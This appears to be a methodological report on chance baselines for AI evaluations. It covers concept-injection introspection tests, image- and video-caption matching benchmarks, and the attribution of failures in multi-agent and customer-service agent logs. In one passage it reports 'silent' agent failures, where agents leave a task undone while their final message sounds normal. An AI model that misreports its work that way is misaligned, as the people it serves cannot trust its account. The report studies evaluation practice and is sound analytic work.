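Another AI model judged the replies. A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the layer and injection strength that worked best.

The 20% is a joint score on positive items, so its baseline is f × g. Lindsey ran 100 control trials without an injection, and none of the standard Claude models gave a false alarm. That doesn't prove that f is zero, because a model with a low false-alarm rate could easily get through 100 controls without one. The chance of doing so is (1 − f)^100. For n controls, the highest rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time is

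1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is 3.0% for 100 controls. Even a guesser that named the right concept every time it said yes would then succeed on at most 3% of injected trials, so false alarms can't explain the 20%.

The false-alarm rate is less certain when there are fewer control trials. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. They found no false alarms in 30 controls for Qwen3-235B or in 50 for Llama 3.1 405B, so the true rates could be as high as 9.5% and 5.8%. Qwen reported an injection on 53.9% of coherent trials at its best layer and 3.6% at its worst, while Llama did so on 31.7% and 4.3%. The rates at the best layers are clearly above those limits, but there are too few controls to show that the rates at the worst layers exceed the false-alarm rate.

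The false-alarm rate matters even if a study only counts replies that also name the right concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the joint rate of detecting and identifying the concept for several versions of OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model. One official version had gone through preference training, which teaches a model to favour better replies over worse ones. It claimed detection 9.8 percentage points more often on injected trials than on controls, and its joint rate was 3.5%. Another version, trained only to imitate the better replies, claimed detection 13.5 points less often on injected trials than on controls, yet its joint rate was higher, at 4.6%. The second version looks better on the joint rate alone, even though it failed to tell injected trials from controls. Macar and colleagues therefore credit a model with introspective awareness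 only if its detection rate exceeds its false-alarm rate.

Controls without an injection can still give a misleading baseline, because the injection might make a model more inclined to say yes to anything. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detecting the Disturbance* on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. They compared the model's raw scores for the words "YES" and "NO", and counted any shift towards "YES" as a detection. With strong injections in the first layer, this gave an accuracy of 97.3%, against a supposed chance level of 50%. But the same injections shifted the scores by about the same amount on unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The average shift was 3.19 points for the detection question and 3.22 for the unrelated ones. This was too small to change the typical answer, because the model initially favoured "NO" by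 3.96 points.

Lindsey ran a similar check on Claude Opus 4.1 and found no increase in yes answers to unrelated questions. Lederman and Mahowald also found little general bias in their models, but questions that resembled the original prompt gave a different result. At one layer and strength where Qwen otherwise performed well, injections made it claim to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time. On 16.3% of coherent trials, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes to the real question more often than to either of these, so some of the effect remains. But at many other layers, it was as likely to say yes when asked whether a different model had received an injection as when asked the real question.

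I think these questions set a better baseline than a control without an injection. The most informative false-alarm rate comes from trials that have the injection and a similar question whose right answer is no.

Wording can also move detection from chance to well above it. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed an earlier message, then removed it before asking the question. With a plain description of the procedure, the probability of a yes was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without, a balanced accuracy of about 50%. Adding a document that explained how a model might be able to introspect raised these probabilities to 39.9% and 0.8%, and balanced accuracy to 70%. With the same document, Llama-3.3-70B's false-alarm rate rose to 97% and its balanced accuracy fell to 37.9%, below 50% because it said yes less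 often with an injection than without one.

### Naming the concept

In Lindsey's design, the model never sees the list of 50 concepts, so a guesser could answer with any word and the chance of naming the right concept is not simply 1/50. Judges also accept closely related words, which makes some concepts easier to guess than others.

Models also guess some words more often than others. Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept 4,733 times in Lederman and Mahowald's main experiment, and 75% of those wrong answers were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. Lindsey found that "apple" and "elephant" were the most frequent words in false alarms from a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals. Lederman and Mahowald take the pattern as evidence that models can detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it.

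Guessing one word more often than others changes the chance level for individual concepts more than it changes the average. Suppose a test uses ten concepts equally often and one of them is "apple". A guesser that says "apple" 75% of the time, and otherwise names things that aren't on the list, would be right on 75% of the apple trials and none of the others. Its average would be 7.5%, slightly below 1/10. Someone who saw only the apple trials would mistake this guessing for introspection.

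Pearson-Vogel and colleagues deal with this by calculating a lift for each concept:

lift = probability of naming the concept when it was injected / average probability of naming it

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was given a numbered list of nine concepts, shuffled between trials, and asked which one had been injected. The figures below come from the probabilities at layer 62 of 64, after removing the "no injection" option, so they are not the model's final answers. A lift of 1 means the injection made no difference. I calculated the last column from the others.

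| Concept | When injected (%) | Average over all nine injections (%) | Lift | When another concept was injected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7 | 43.0 | 2.3 | 35.9 |
| Truth | 95.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 24.1 |
| Love | 38.9 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 0.6 |
| Bread | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Death | 5.9 | 10.7 | 0.6 | 11.3 |

The hit rate for "programming" is almost perfect, far above the uniform chance level of 11.1%, but the model also favoured "programming" on more than a third of the trials where something else was injected. "Love" has a much lower hit rate but is better evidence that the injection affected the answer, because the model hardly ever chose it when something else was injected.

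Lift understates such cases because the average in its denominator includes the trials where the concept was injected, so with nine concepts lift can never exceed 9. Dividing by the last column instead gives about 2.8 for "programming" and nearly 70 for "love".

The mean hit rate over all nine concepts is 29.7%. The right baseline for this mean is 11.1%. Each concept was injected equally often, so any guesser that ignores the injection averages exactly 1/9, even if it names some concepts more often than others.

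An evaluator could do something similar with open answers by marking each reply a second time against a concept from a different trial. If a model names the right concept on 14% of trials and the concept from the other trial on 2%, its chance level is 2%. This baseline accounts for words the model uses often and for lenient judging.

Beating that level still doesn't show that the model noticed the injection. Adding the idea of bread to a model's activations makes it more likely to say "bread" in any conversation. Macar and colleagues tested naming separately from detection in Gemma3-27B by starting its reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about". The model then named the right concept 57.7% of the time. Some internal features push the model towards answering no, and an injection suppresses them. When the researchers restored these features to their no-injection levels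 during injected trials, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, but naming fell only to 46.2%. Most of the model's ability to name the concept therefore doesn't depend on whatever lets it report an injection.

### Locating the injection

Asking the model which of ten sentences contained the injection avoids both problems, because a general bias towards yes can't help it choose between sentences and the concept itself doesn't indicate the position.

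Hahami and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B ten numbered sentences and injected a concept into one of them. They repeated each trial with the injection in each of the ten positions, so a model that always answered "sentence 3" would score exactly 10%. With the best injection strength for each layer, the model reached 88% at layer 2, 76% at layer 3 and 65% at layer 4. Beyond layer 8 its accuracy fell to chance. They tried 77 combinations of layer and strength, but the best of 77 random guessers with 500 answers each would be expected to score about 13%, so picking the best settings can't explain the high scores.

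They also tested whether the model could tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, and swapped the two strengths in the second half of each trial. They write that a trial is correct if the model gets both halves right, which a coin-flipper would do 25% of the time. But they also say that the final accuracy averages the two halves, which fits their reported chance level of 50% and the 47% average in later layers. The best result, 83%, is well above that 50% level.

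Locating an injection may not require much self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) used nine sentences, so chance was 11.1%. They also trained a simple external classifier to find the injection from the model's activations. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were exactly at chance. By the end of the base model's training, the model had reached 89.6%. The classifier got 37.2% on an untrained network with random weights. To check the chance level, Rubin and colleagues shuffled the labels and got 11.3%. An injection's position is therefore easy to read from the activations, and a model could learn to report it without any broader ability to inspect its own computation.

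None of these location tests has a "nothing there" option. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds one. The model is given ten labeled words, one of which may have received an injection, and must answer with that word's label or "none". Zou and colleagues score injected and clean trials separately. They use digits, letters or words as labels, in order or shuffled, because a model might otherwise have learned to associate particular positions with particular labels.

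Averaged over the six kinds of labels, the three models found the right position on 44% to 66% of injected trials and correctly answered "none" on 63% to 89% of clean ones. Zou and colleagues compare the position scores with a 10% baseline for guessing among ten positions. A guesser that chose uniformly among the ten positions and "none" would score 1/11, or 9.1%. A guesser that named a position only as often as each model did on clean trials (its false-alarm rate, f) would score f/10, which is between 1% and 4% for these averages.

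The worst case shows why both scores are needed. With shuffled digits, LLaMA 3.1 8B found 35.7% of injections, several times what any guessing strategy would average. But it also reported an injection on 26 of the 30 clean prompts. If half the trials were clean, its overall accuracy would be 24.5%, about half the 50% it would get by always answering "none".

These scores also come from unusually favourable concepts. Zou and colleagues first tried a large vocabulary and kept the 300 concepts that each model located best. They ran the final tests on new sets of words, so lucky results in the selection round wouldn't carry over. An arbitrary concept would probably still be harder to locate.

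As a further control, they replaced the concept vectors with random directions of the same size. The results below are for digits in order. In the last column, I calculated the score a guesser would get if it named a position as often as the model did.

| Model | Right position, concept vector (%) | Right position, random direction (%) | Any position named, random direction (%) | Matching guesser (%) |
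|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 48.3 | 0.84 | 3.37 | 0.34 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 71.6 | 6.71 | 24.90 | 2.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2 | 0.00 | 4.59 | 0.46 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that random directions essentially fail, because every score is below 10% and the models name a position no more often than they do on clean prompts. The second point is good evidence that random directions don't trigger detection. The comparison with 10% is less convincing, because the models answered "none" most of the time. When they did name a position, LLaMA was right 27% of the time and Qwen 25%. Guesses unrelated to the injection would have been right 10% of the time, because each injection position occurred equally often.

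Gemma's score of zero also differs from chance. Gemma named a position in about 8,000 of 180,000 trials, and random guessing would have been right in about 800 of those, but Gemma was right in fewer than ten. The random injection seems to have steered its answers away from the affected word, so they did depend on where the injection was.

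## What changes when one part of the answer constrains another?

The product rule assumes that the guesser fills in each field independently. When one part of an answer limits what another part can be, a sensible guesser won't do that. The general rule is the chain rule of probability:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Here A means guessing the first field correctly, and B means guessing the second correctly. P(B given A) is the chance of getting the second field right when the first is right. If the first guess doesn't affect the second, P(B given A) equals P(B), and the formula reduces to the product rule. The f × g baseline for the introspection experiments already used the chain rule, since g was the chance of naming the right concept given that the guesser had claimed to notice one.

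### An agent and its step

Suppose four agents take turns to produce a log of 20 steps, and a monitor must name both the agent that caused the failure and the step where it happened. The log shows who acted at each step, so a guesser can pick a step at random and name the agent that acted there. If the step is right, the agent is too, so the chance of getting both right is 1 in 20, rather than the 1 in 80 (1/4 × 1/20) that the product rule gives.

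Applying the chain rule in the other order, agent first and then step, gives the same answer. If the agent at fault took 8 of the 20 steps, this guesser names the right agent 8 times in 20. When it does, it also has the right step 1 time in 8, so its chance of getting both right is 8/20 × 1/8 = 1/20.

If a guesser picks the two fields independently, most of its answers are impossible, such as blaming an agent for a step that another agent took. If the instructions permit such answers, a uniform guesser scores 1 in 80. I would still use 1 in 20 as the baseline, because a guesser can reach it without any information about what went wrong, by picking a step at random and copying the name next to it.

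Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) set this task with real logs in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Their data set, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed runs by 127 systems, each a team of language-model agents trying to answer a question. An algorithm assembled most of the teams, one per question, and their logs have at most 10 steps. The remaining logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have 5 to 130 steps. Exactly one agent acts at each step.

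Three experts labeled each log with the agent responsible and the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. This took them 84 hours in total, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels.

Zhang and colleagues score the agent and the step separately and give a random baseline for each. The last two rows below follow from the first two.

| Baseline | Algorithm-built teams (%) | Magentic-One (%) |
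|---|---|---|
| Agent, random | 29.10 | 12.00 |
| Step, random | 19.06 | 4.16 |
| Both, by the product rule | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Both, consistent guesser | 19.06 | 4.16 |

The right baseline for the whole answer on the algorithm-built teams is therefore 19.06%, more than three times the product. No guesser can get both fields right more often than it gets the step right, and the consistent guesser reaches that limit because it gets both right whenever its step is right. The best step accuracy on these logs was 25.51%, from a method that shows GPT-4o the log one step at a time and stops at the first mistake GPT-4o reports. The method always names the agent that took that step, so its joint accuracy is also 25.51%. That is nearly five times the product but only a third above the consistent guesser.

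Another method, All-at-Once, gives the model the whole log and asks for the agent and the step. Zhang and colleagues report that its average step accuracy was below random. The shortfall comes entirely from the algorithm-built teams, where it averaged 13.0% against a random baseline of 19.06%. On Magentic-One it averaged 4.4%, slightly above the baseline of 4.16%.

That shortfall may be an artefact of the baseline. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) count an average of 8.7 steps in the logs from algorithm-built teams. With that average and between 2 and 10 steps in every log, a uniform guess at the step would be right at most about 17% of the time. Their random baseline, calculated on test sets of half the logs, is 12.10%. By that standard, All-at-Once performs at chance.

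The agent baseline for Magentic-One, by contrast, looks too low. Its logs contain 5.7 agents on average, so a uniform guess should be right at least 17.5% of the time, not 12.00%. The random guesser in the original study seems not to have guessed uniformly. The joint chance for the algorithm-built teams may therefore be nearer 12% than 19%, though even 12% is more than double the product.

A system can also do well on one field and badly on the other. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues ran All-at-Once with GPT-4o on Magentic-One logs, it named the right agent in 59.77% of cases but the right step in only 6.90%. Each test set had 29 logs, so 6.90% is two logs, and guessing would get about one and a half. The method names the agent directly instead of deriving it from the step, so the two fields can contradict each other. Whether or not they do, joint accuracy can't exceed the step accuracy of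 6.90%. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues conclude that a judge often blames the right agent for the wrong reason. Agent accuracy may also be higher because one agent, the web browser, is at fault more often than any other.

The chain rule helps in judging methods that work in stages. Zhang and colleagues built a hybrid that uses All-at-Once to name an agent, then searches only that agent's steps for the mistake. On Magentic-One logs, it named the right agent 57.02% of the time and the right step 12.28% of the time. The two methods it combines found the right step 4.39% and 7.90% of the time when used alone. When the hybrid named the right agent, it also found the right step 21.5% of the time (12.28/57.02).

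Part of that improvement needs no skill in the second stage. Suppose the agent at fault took a third of the steps in every log. Guessing among only that agent's steps would triple the chance of picking the right step, from 4.16% to about 12.5%. The hybrid picks the right agent 57.02% of the time, so with blind guessing in the second stage it would find the right step about 7.1% of the time. Its actual 12.28% is still higher, but 7.1% is a fairer baseline than 4.16%.

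When the grader accepts near misses, an accepted step no longer guarantees the right agent, because neighbouring steps often belong to different agents. The chance of getting both right is then the chance of guessing a step close enough, multiplied by the chance that the agent at that step is the right one. The step baseline also rises. On Magentic-One logs, the step accuracy of All-at-Once rises from 12.07% when the grader allows an error of one step to 43.10% when it allows five. In a log of the median length, 32 steps, a grader that allows an error of five accepts up to 11 steps, so a random guess is right up to 34% of the time.

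### Two images and two captions

In matching tasks, getting one part right makes the next more likely to be right without settling it. Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, test whether models that handle both pictures and text pay attention to word order. Each of the 400 items has two images and two captions made of the same words, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The model sees one image and one caption at a time and gives the pair a similarity score, so each item produces four scores. Three measures use them:

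- The text score is 1 if, for each image, the right caption scores higher than the wrong one.
- The image score is 1 if, for each caption, the right image scores higher than the wrong one.
- The group score is 1 if the text score and the image score are both 1.

A guesser can give each image-text pair a random similarity score. The text score depends on two comparisons, one for each image. The comparisons use different similarity scores, so they are independent, and the chance of getting both right is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The chance for the image score is also 1/4, for the same reason.

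For the group score, both right pairs must score higher than both wrong pairs. The highest of the four similarity scores must belong to a right pair, which has a probability of 2/4. The second highest must then belong to the other right pair, which has a probability of 1/3. The chance of both is 2/4 × 1/3 = 1/6, or 16.67%.

If the text and image scores were independent, the chance that both are 1 would be 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. But both depend on the same four numbers, and a right pair that scores higher than one wrong pair probably has a high score, which makes it more likely to score higher than the other wrong pair too. Given a text score of 1, the chance that the image score is also 1 is therefore 2/3 instead of 1/4, so the chance that both are 1 is 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6.

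A guesser that tossed a separate coin for each of the four comparisons would have a 1/16 chance, or 6.25%, of getting all four right. Some of its answers would be circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, which no set of similarity scores could produce.

Thrush and colleagues use the correct baseline of 16.67%. All 19 model versions they tested had group scores below it, with the highest at 14.50%. Nine would have appeared to beat chance if the baseline had been 6.25%.

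A model can have a group score below 1/6 without misreading the captions. If it scores one of an item's images higher than the other for both captions, its image score and group score on that item are zero. Thrush and colleagues suggest this explanation for items whose images come from the same photo series, where most models had a group score of 0%. A random guesser doesn't consistently prefer one image, so it can outscore a model that does.

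### Four separate questions

*Vinoground* (Zhang, Cai and Lee, 2024) adapts Winoground to short videos. Each of its 500 items has two videos and two captions that differ in the order of events, such as a man eating before or after he watches television. It keeps Winoground's three measures and their chance levels of 25%, 25% and 16.67%.

The 16.67% baseline applies to the three models that produce similarity scores. The others generate text, so they answer four separate questions about each item. Two questions show a video and ask which caption, A or B, describes it. The other two give a caption and ask which of two video segments matches. No shared scores connect these answers, so a model that guesses each one independently gets a group score of 6.25% on average.

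The results support the lower figure. Four of the weakest text-generating models, one of them tested both with and without written reasoning, had group scores between 6.2% and 6.8%. Their text and video scores were all within four percentage points of 25%. If guessing produced a group score of 16.67% in this format, we would expect these models to score near that.

As a control, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the questions without any video frames. It had a text score of 10.0% and a video score of 24.6%. The product of these is 2.5%, and its group score was 2.0%. The low text score shows that GPT-4o tended to choose the same caption for both videos, which guarantees one wrong answer out of two. A biased model can therefore also score below 6.25%.

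The choice of baseline determines whether some models score above chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's group score of 10.6% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's 10.2% are well below the 16.67% baseline but above the 6.25% one. A coin-flipper would get about 31 of the 500 items fully right, and Claude got 53. GPT-4o did best, scoring 35.0% when it reasoned step by step. Its chance-adjusted score is 22% with the higher baseline and 31% with the lower one. People had a group score of 90%, so the gap between them and the models is large with either baseline.

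### Choosing the best matching

The chance level rises if the test-taker can use the fact that each caption belongs to exactly one image. With two images and two captions, there are only two ways to pair them, so a guesser that picks one has a 1/2 chance of getting everything right.

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, propose scoring models this way. Their GroupMatch score adds up the similarity scores for each complete matching and counts the item as correct if the right matching has the highest total. They calculate the chance levels for k images and k captions when similarity scores are random:

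- usual group score: (k − 1)! / (2k − 1)!
- GroupMatch: 1/k!

The first formula extends the argument that gave 1/6. With three images and three captions, there are nine similarity scores. The highest must belong to one of the three right pairs (3/9), and the next highest to another (2/8). The two wrong pairs that mix up those images and captions no longer matter, because they already score below both right pairs they are compared with. That leaves five scores, and the last right pair must have the highest of them (1/5). The product is 1/60.

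| Images and captions | Independent guesses, every choice right | Random scores, usual group score | Random scores, GroupMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of each | 1/16 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 3 of each | 1/729 | 1/60 | 1/6 |
| 4 of each | 1/65,536 | 1/840 | 1/24 |

The last column is the chance of putting k labels in k boxes without reuse.

Switching from the usual score to GroupMatch raised SigLIP-B16, a model that gives similarity scores directly, from 10.25% to 67% on Winoground. It raised GPT-4.1, whose similarity scores come from the probabilities it assigns to its answers, from 69.75% to 91.38%. But a random guesser would also have gone from 16.7% to 50%. The adjusted figures below are this report's calculations, not Zhu and colleagues', and apply the chance-adjusted formula to the published scores, with chance at 1/6 for the usual score and 1/2 for GroupMatch. MMVP-VLM and ColorSwap are two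 other tests in the same format.

| Model and test | Usual score (%) | Adjusted (%) | GroupMatch (%) | Adjusted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP-B16, Winoground | 10.25 | −7.7 | 67.00 | 34.0 |
| SigLIP-B16, MMVP-VLM | 22.96 | 7.6 | 81.48 | 63.0 |
| SigLIP-B16, ColorSwap | 30.33 | 16.4 | 88.00 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4.1, Winoground | 69.75 | 63.7 | 91.38 | 82.8 |
| GPT-4.1, MMVP-VLM | 68.15 | 61.8 | 88.52 | 77.0 |
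| GPT-4.1, ColorSwap | 91.08 | 89.3 | 97.42 | 94.8 |

All six adjusted scores still rise, so the higher chance level can't explain all of the gains. It accounts for 12 of the 21.6 points GPT-4.1 gains on Winoground, since a system whose adjusted score stayed at 63.7% would get 81.9% under GroupMatch.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the usual score undercounts ability because it can reject a model that has identified the right matching. Suppose a model gives these similarity scores:

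| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Image 2 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Caption 1 belongs to image 1 and caption 2 to image 2. The model scores the right caption higher for each image, but it scores image 2 higher than image 1 for both captions, so it picks the wrong image for caption 1 and its group score is 0. GroupMatch counts the item as correct because the right matching adds up to 0.90 and the wrong one to 0.82. Adding a constant to every score for one image doesn't change which matching has the higher total, so GroupMatch isn't affected by this kind of bias toward one image, which can push models below chance on the usual group score.

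They also point out that a model can turn a correct matching into a correct group score without an answer key. It picks the matching with the highest total similarity, then trains on that matching until its similarity scores agree with it. A random guesser could do the same and would get a group score of 50%, so the baseline for the usual group score is 1/6 only if the system can't use the one-to-one rule.

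Other researchers have also found the usual group score harsh. In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) asked three models to find the right image for each caption among all 800 in the test. The right image was in the top five 72.4% of the time for CLIP, 45.0% for UNITER and 18.6% for LXMERT, compared with 0.6% for random choice. These models' original group scores were all below chance, so the group score had hidden large differences between them. But the retrieval test doesn't require a model to tell an item's two images apart, so it is weak evidence about how models handle word order.

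I find the argument for GroupMatch convincing when the goal is to test whether a model's similarity scores contain information about word order. SigLIP-B16's adjusted score of 34% on Winoground shows that they do, even though its usual score was below chance. The usual score instead measures whether each comparison is right without the help of the others. That matters in a search engine, for example, where a user types one caption and there is no second caption to pair with the remaining image.

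Zhu and colleagues then trained models repeatedly on the matchings each model was most confident about. SigLIP-B16's score on Winoground rose from 67% to 72.5%. Both scores use GroupMatch, which has a chance level of 1/2, so a change of baseline can't explain the gain. Adjusted for chance, the score rose from 34% to 45%.

### The comparison with people

The claim that GPT-4.1 surpassed the estimated human score of 85.5% on Winoground is based on its score of 91.38%. The human score uses the usual group measure, where chance for random similarity scores is 1/6. After adjusting for chance, the human score is 82.6%, almost the same as GPT-4.1's adjusted score of 82.8%. The apparent six-point lead comes from comparing scores with different chance levels.

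Even 1/6 is too high a baseline for the human score. Thrush and colleagues showed crowd workers one image and one caption at a time and asked whether they matched. At least ten workers judged each pair, and the share who said yes became its similarity score. Two pairs can therefore tie, which the group score counts as a failure. If ten workers per pair answered by tossing coins, the chance of a correct group score would be about 10.9%. Using that figure raises the adjusted human score slightly, to 83.7%.

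The workers' voting format probably matters more than the chance level. Diwan and colleagues note that models gave graded scores, while workers could only answer yes or no. Some captions arguably fit both images, so even a perfect respondent who saw the pairs separately could fail. Thrush and colleagues expected human scores to be substantially higher if people saw both images and both captions together.

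In one example, all ten workers accepted the caption "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both images, and the item failed because of this tie. But the workers preferred the right image for the other caption, so the correct matching had more votes in total, and GroupMatch would have counted the item as correct.

GroupMatch can't lower the human score, because whenever both correct pairs score higher than both wrong pairs, the correct matching also has the higher total. People would score at least 85.5% under the rule that gave GPT-4.1 its 91.38%, and the magnifying-glass item suggests they would score more. Under the usual rule, for which both results are available, people score 85.5% and GPT-4.1 scores 69.75%.

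## Can a guesser that ignores the content do better than uniform chance?

It can if some answers are correct more often than others. The uniform guesser still scores 1/m on a field with m values, but two other guessers score higher when the answer key is uneven. Let pᵢ be the share of items on which value i is correct.

- A sampling guesser gives each answer as often as it is correct, but at random. It picks value i with probability pᵢ and is then right with probability pᵢ, so its expected score is Σpᵢ².
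- A constant guesser always gives the commonest answer, so it scores max p.

For example, if a fault is a timeout in 60% of logs and a wrong tool call in 40%, guessing uniformly scores 50% on average, sampling guesses in those proportions scores 52% (0.36 + 0.16), and always guessing timeout scores 60%. Sampling never beats the best constant answer, because its expected score, Σpᵢ², is a weighted average of the shares pᵢ and can't exceed the largest share. It also never does worse than uniform guessing, which scores 1/m with m possible values, and the two are equal only when all values are equally common. Psychologists call the sampling strategy probability matching, and people often use it even though always picking the most common answer would be right more often.

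With a multi-part answer, these formulas apply to complete answers. Suppose a monitor must report which of two agents failed and whether the agent stopped early or did something wrong. The correct answers have these frequencies:

| | Stopped early | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 40% | 10% |
| Coder | 10% | 40% |

The uniform guesser gets both fields right 25% of the time. The sampling guesser gets 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.16 = 34%, and always answering "planner, stopped early" gets 40%. Multiplying the shares of each field's most common value gives only 25%, because each agent and each kind of failure accounts for half the cases.

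The product can also be too high. If the four frequencies, reading across the rows, were 30%, 35%, 35% and 0%, "planner" and "stopped early" would each be right 65% of the time, for a product of 42%. But both would be right on only 30% of logs, and the best constant answer would get 35%.

This matters because scikit-learn's *DummyClassifier*, a standard Python tool for computing such baselines, calculates the frequencies separately for each field. On the table above, its sampling guesser would average 25%, not 34%. Joining the fields into a single label before running it avoids the problem. *DummyClassifier*'s uniform guesser chooses only among values that occur in the labels, so unused categories don't lower the baseline.

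In a small test, the most common answer may be common only by luck. Suppose 100 logs have correct reports spread at random over 200 possible ones. Some report will usually be correct for at least three logs, so picking the most common report from the answer key and guessing it every time would usually score at least 3%, six times the joint chance of 0.5%. Choosing the answer on some items and scoring it on the others avoids this problem. If a test is too small to split, the best-of-several random baseline from Yauney and Mimno gives a rough idea of how much luck can add to the score.

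### Naming the last step

A guesser can also exploit where the correct answer tends to be. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tests rules that name a step in a failed run without reading it. The agents are language models that serve simulated airline and retail customers by looking up and changing records in a database. A run succeeds if the database ends in the right state. Many failures are silent, meaning the agent leaves the job undone, but no error appears and the final message sounds normal.

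To label the step where a run went wrong, Naagarajan and Streif replay it:

1. They apply the correct changes to a fresh copy of the database and record the resulting state.
2. They go through the changes the agent made, checking after each one whether the correct changes could still produce that state.
3. The earliest change after which they can't is the decisive step.
4. If there is no such change, the agent merely failed to finish, which they call an omission. The label then goes to the point where it gave up, either by handing the customer to a human or by using a tool for the last time.

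In a typical omission, the agent looks up the customer's details and then transfers the customer to a human without changing the reservation. No earlier step made the goal unreachable, so the label goes on the transfer.

One study compares every method with four content-blind rules: always name the first step, always name the middle step, always name the last step, or pick a step uniformly at random. It chooses the best of the three fixed rules on a random half of the runs, scores that rule on the other half, and averages the scores over 2,000 such splits. A method's gain is its accuracy minus this baseline. Holding out half the runs lowers the baseline by about one percentage point on average, a small drop because there are only three rules to choose from.

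The learned method in the table compares the model's activations at each step with those from successful runs and selects the step that differs most. The runs come from Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion (8B) and 70 billion (70B) parameters.

| Data | Failed runs | Runs with one step | Uniform guess (%) | Always last (%) | Learned method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 70B | 39 | 0 | 13.8 | 67 | 31 |
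| Airline, 8B | 34 | 14 | 50.2 | 88 | 53 |
| Retail, 8B | 110 | 13 | 30.9 | 96 | 12 |

Always naming the last step beats the learned method by a wide margin on all three. The learned method's 53% comes from 18 correct answers, but 14 of those were on runs with only one step, where every rule is right. On the other 20 runs it got 4 right, and a uniform guesser would average 3. On the retail data, it got 13 runs right (12%), which is the same as the number of one-step runs, so it apparently got none of the 97 longer runs right.

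The same guesser does well on a two-part answer. Of the 115 retail runs, 110 failed. A guesser that always answered "failed, at the last step" would get both parts right on 106 runs, or 92%. One that tossed a coin for the outcome and picked a step uniformly at random after each "failed" would average about 17%.

The chance-adjusted score is unhelpful here. The last-step rule scores so close to the maximum on the retail data that the learned method's adjusted score is −23.3, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Naagarajan and Streif therefore report the plain difference as their main result.

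Language models that read the whole run also scored below the last-step rule. GPT-4o matched the label on 13 of the 39 airline runs from the 70B agent (33%). On the 32 longer runs, it named one of the first two steps 18 times, which suggests that it was picking the original cause instead of the point where the agent gave up. Naagarajan and Streif tested this explanation with Mistral-Small-24B. When the prompt explained how they label omissions, the model's accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on the 8B airline runs and from 5% to 31% on the 70B ones. Much of its error had come from using a different definition, but it still didn't beat the last-step rule.

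### When there is no decisive step

In a larger set of runs, replay could verify a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). The share was 36.4% for airline runs and 2.3% for retail runs. The other labels follow the give-up convention, which puts them at or near the end of the run whatever the agent did before.

Naagarajan and Streif also scored the rules on 38 failures that did have a verified decisive step. These steps were nearer the middle of the run on average, and the best fixed rule scored 44.2%, compared with 42.5% for a uniform guess. (Uniform chance is high because the runs are short.) The 95% interval for the rule's score is 28.9% to 60.5%, so it could still have a moderate advantage, but the whole interval is far below the 96% on retail runs. The last-step rule's success is therefore mostly due to how the failures were labeled. A system that names an early mistake might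 be more useful to a developer than one that names the transfer to a human, even though it would score lower on this benchmark.

In other settings, the share of failures with a verified decisive step was 87.4% for GPT-4.1 on a set of telecom support tasks and 7.6% for an agent that repairs software. The share also depends on how a decisive step is defined. The 7.6% counts runs in which, after some step, applying the reference repair no longer made the program pass its tests. If the test is only whether the repair still fits the changed files, the share is 52.4%.

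### Who beats the rule?

Naagarajan and Streif made 30 comparisons between a method and its best positional rule, across five benchmarks. The method was still ahead in six of them after correction for the number of comparisons. In all six, a language model was looking for the first wrong step in mathematical solutions, where positional rules do little better than uniform guessing. The model was Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of problems and Mistral-Small-24B on two. On grade-school problems, Qwen2.5-7B found the wrong step 52.0% of the time, against 19.3% for the best rule. These results show that a method can pass the comparison, though none of the methods they ran on agent logs did.

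Several published systems beat positional guessing on agent logs. On the algorithm-built half of Who&When, the collection of failed runs from the previous section, always naming the first step is right 15.9% of the time, while RAFFLES scores 51.6%, AgenTracer-8B 42.9% and CORRECT 38.1%. On the hand-built team's logs, always naming the last step scores 12.1%, compared with 29.3% for CHIEF and 27.6% for RAFFLES. Six of ten published results beat the best positional rule, even after allowing for uncertainty in the rule's score.

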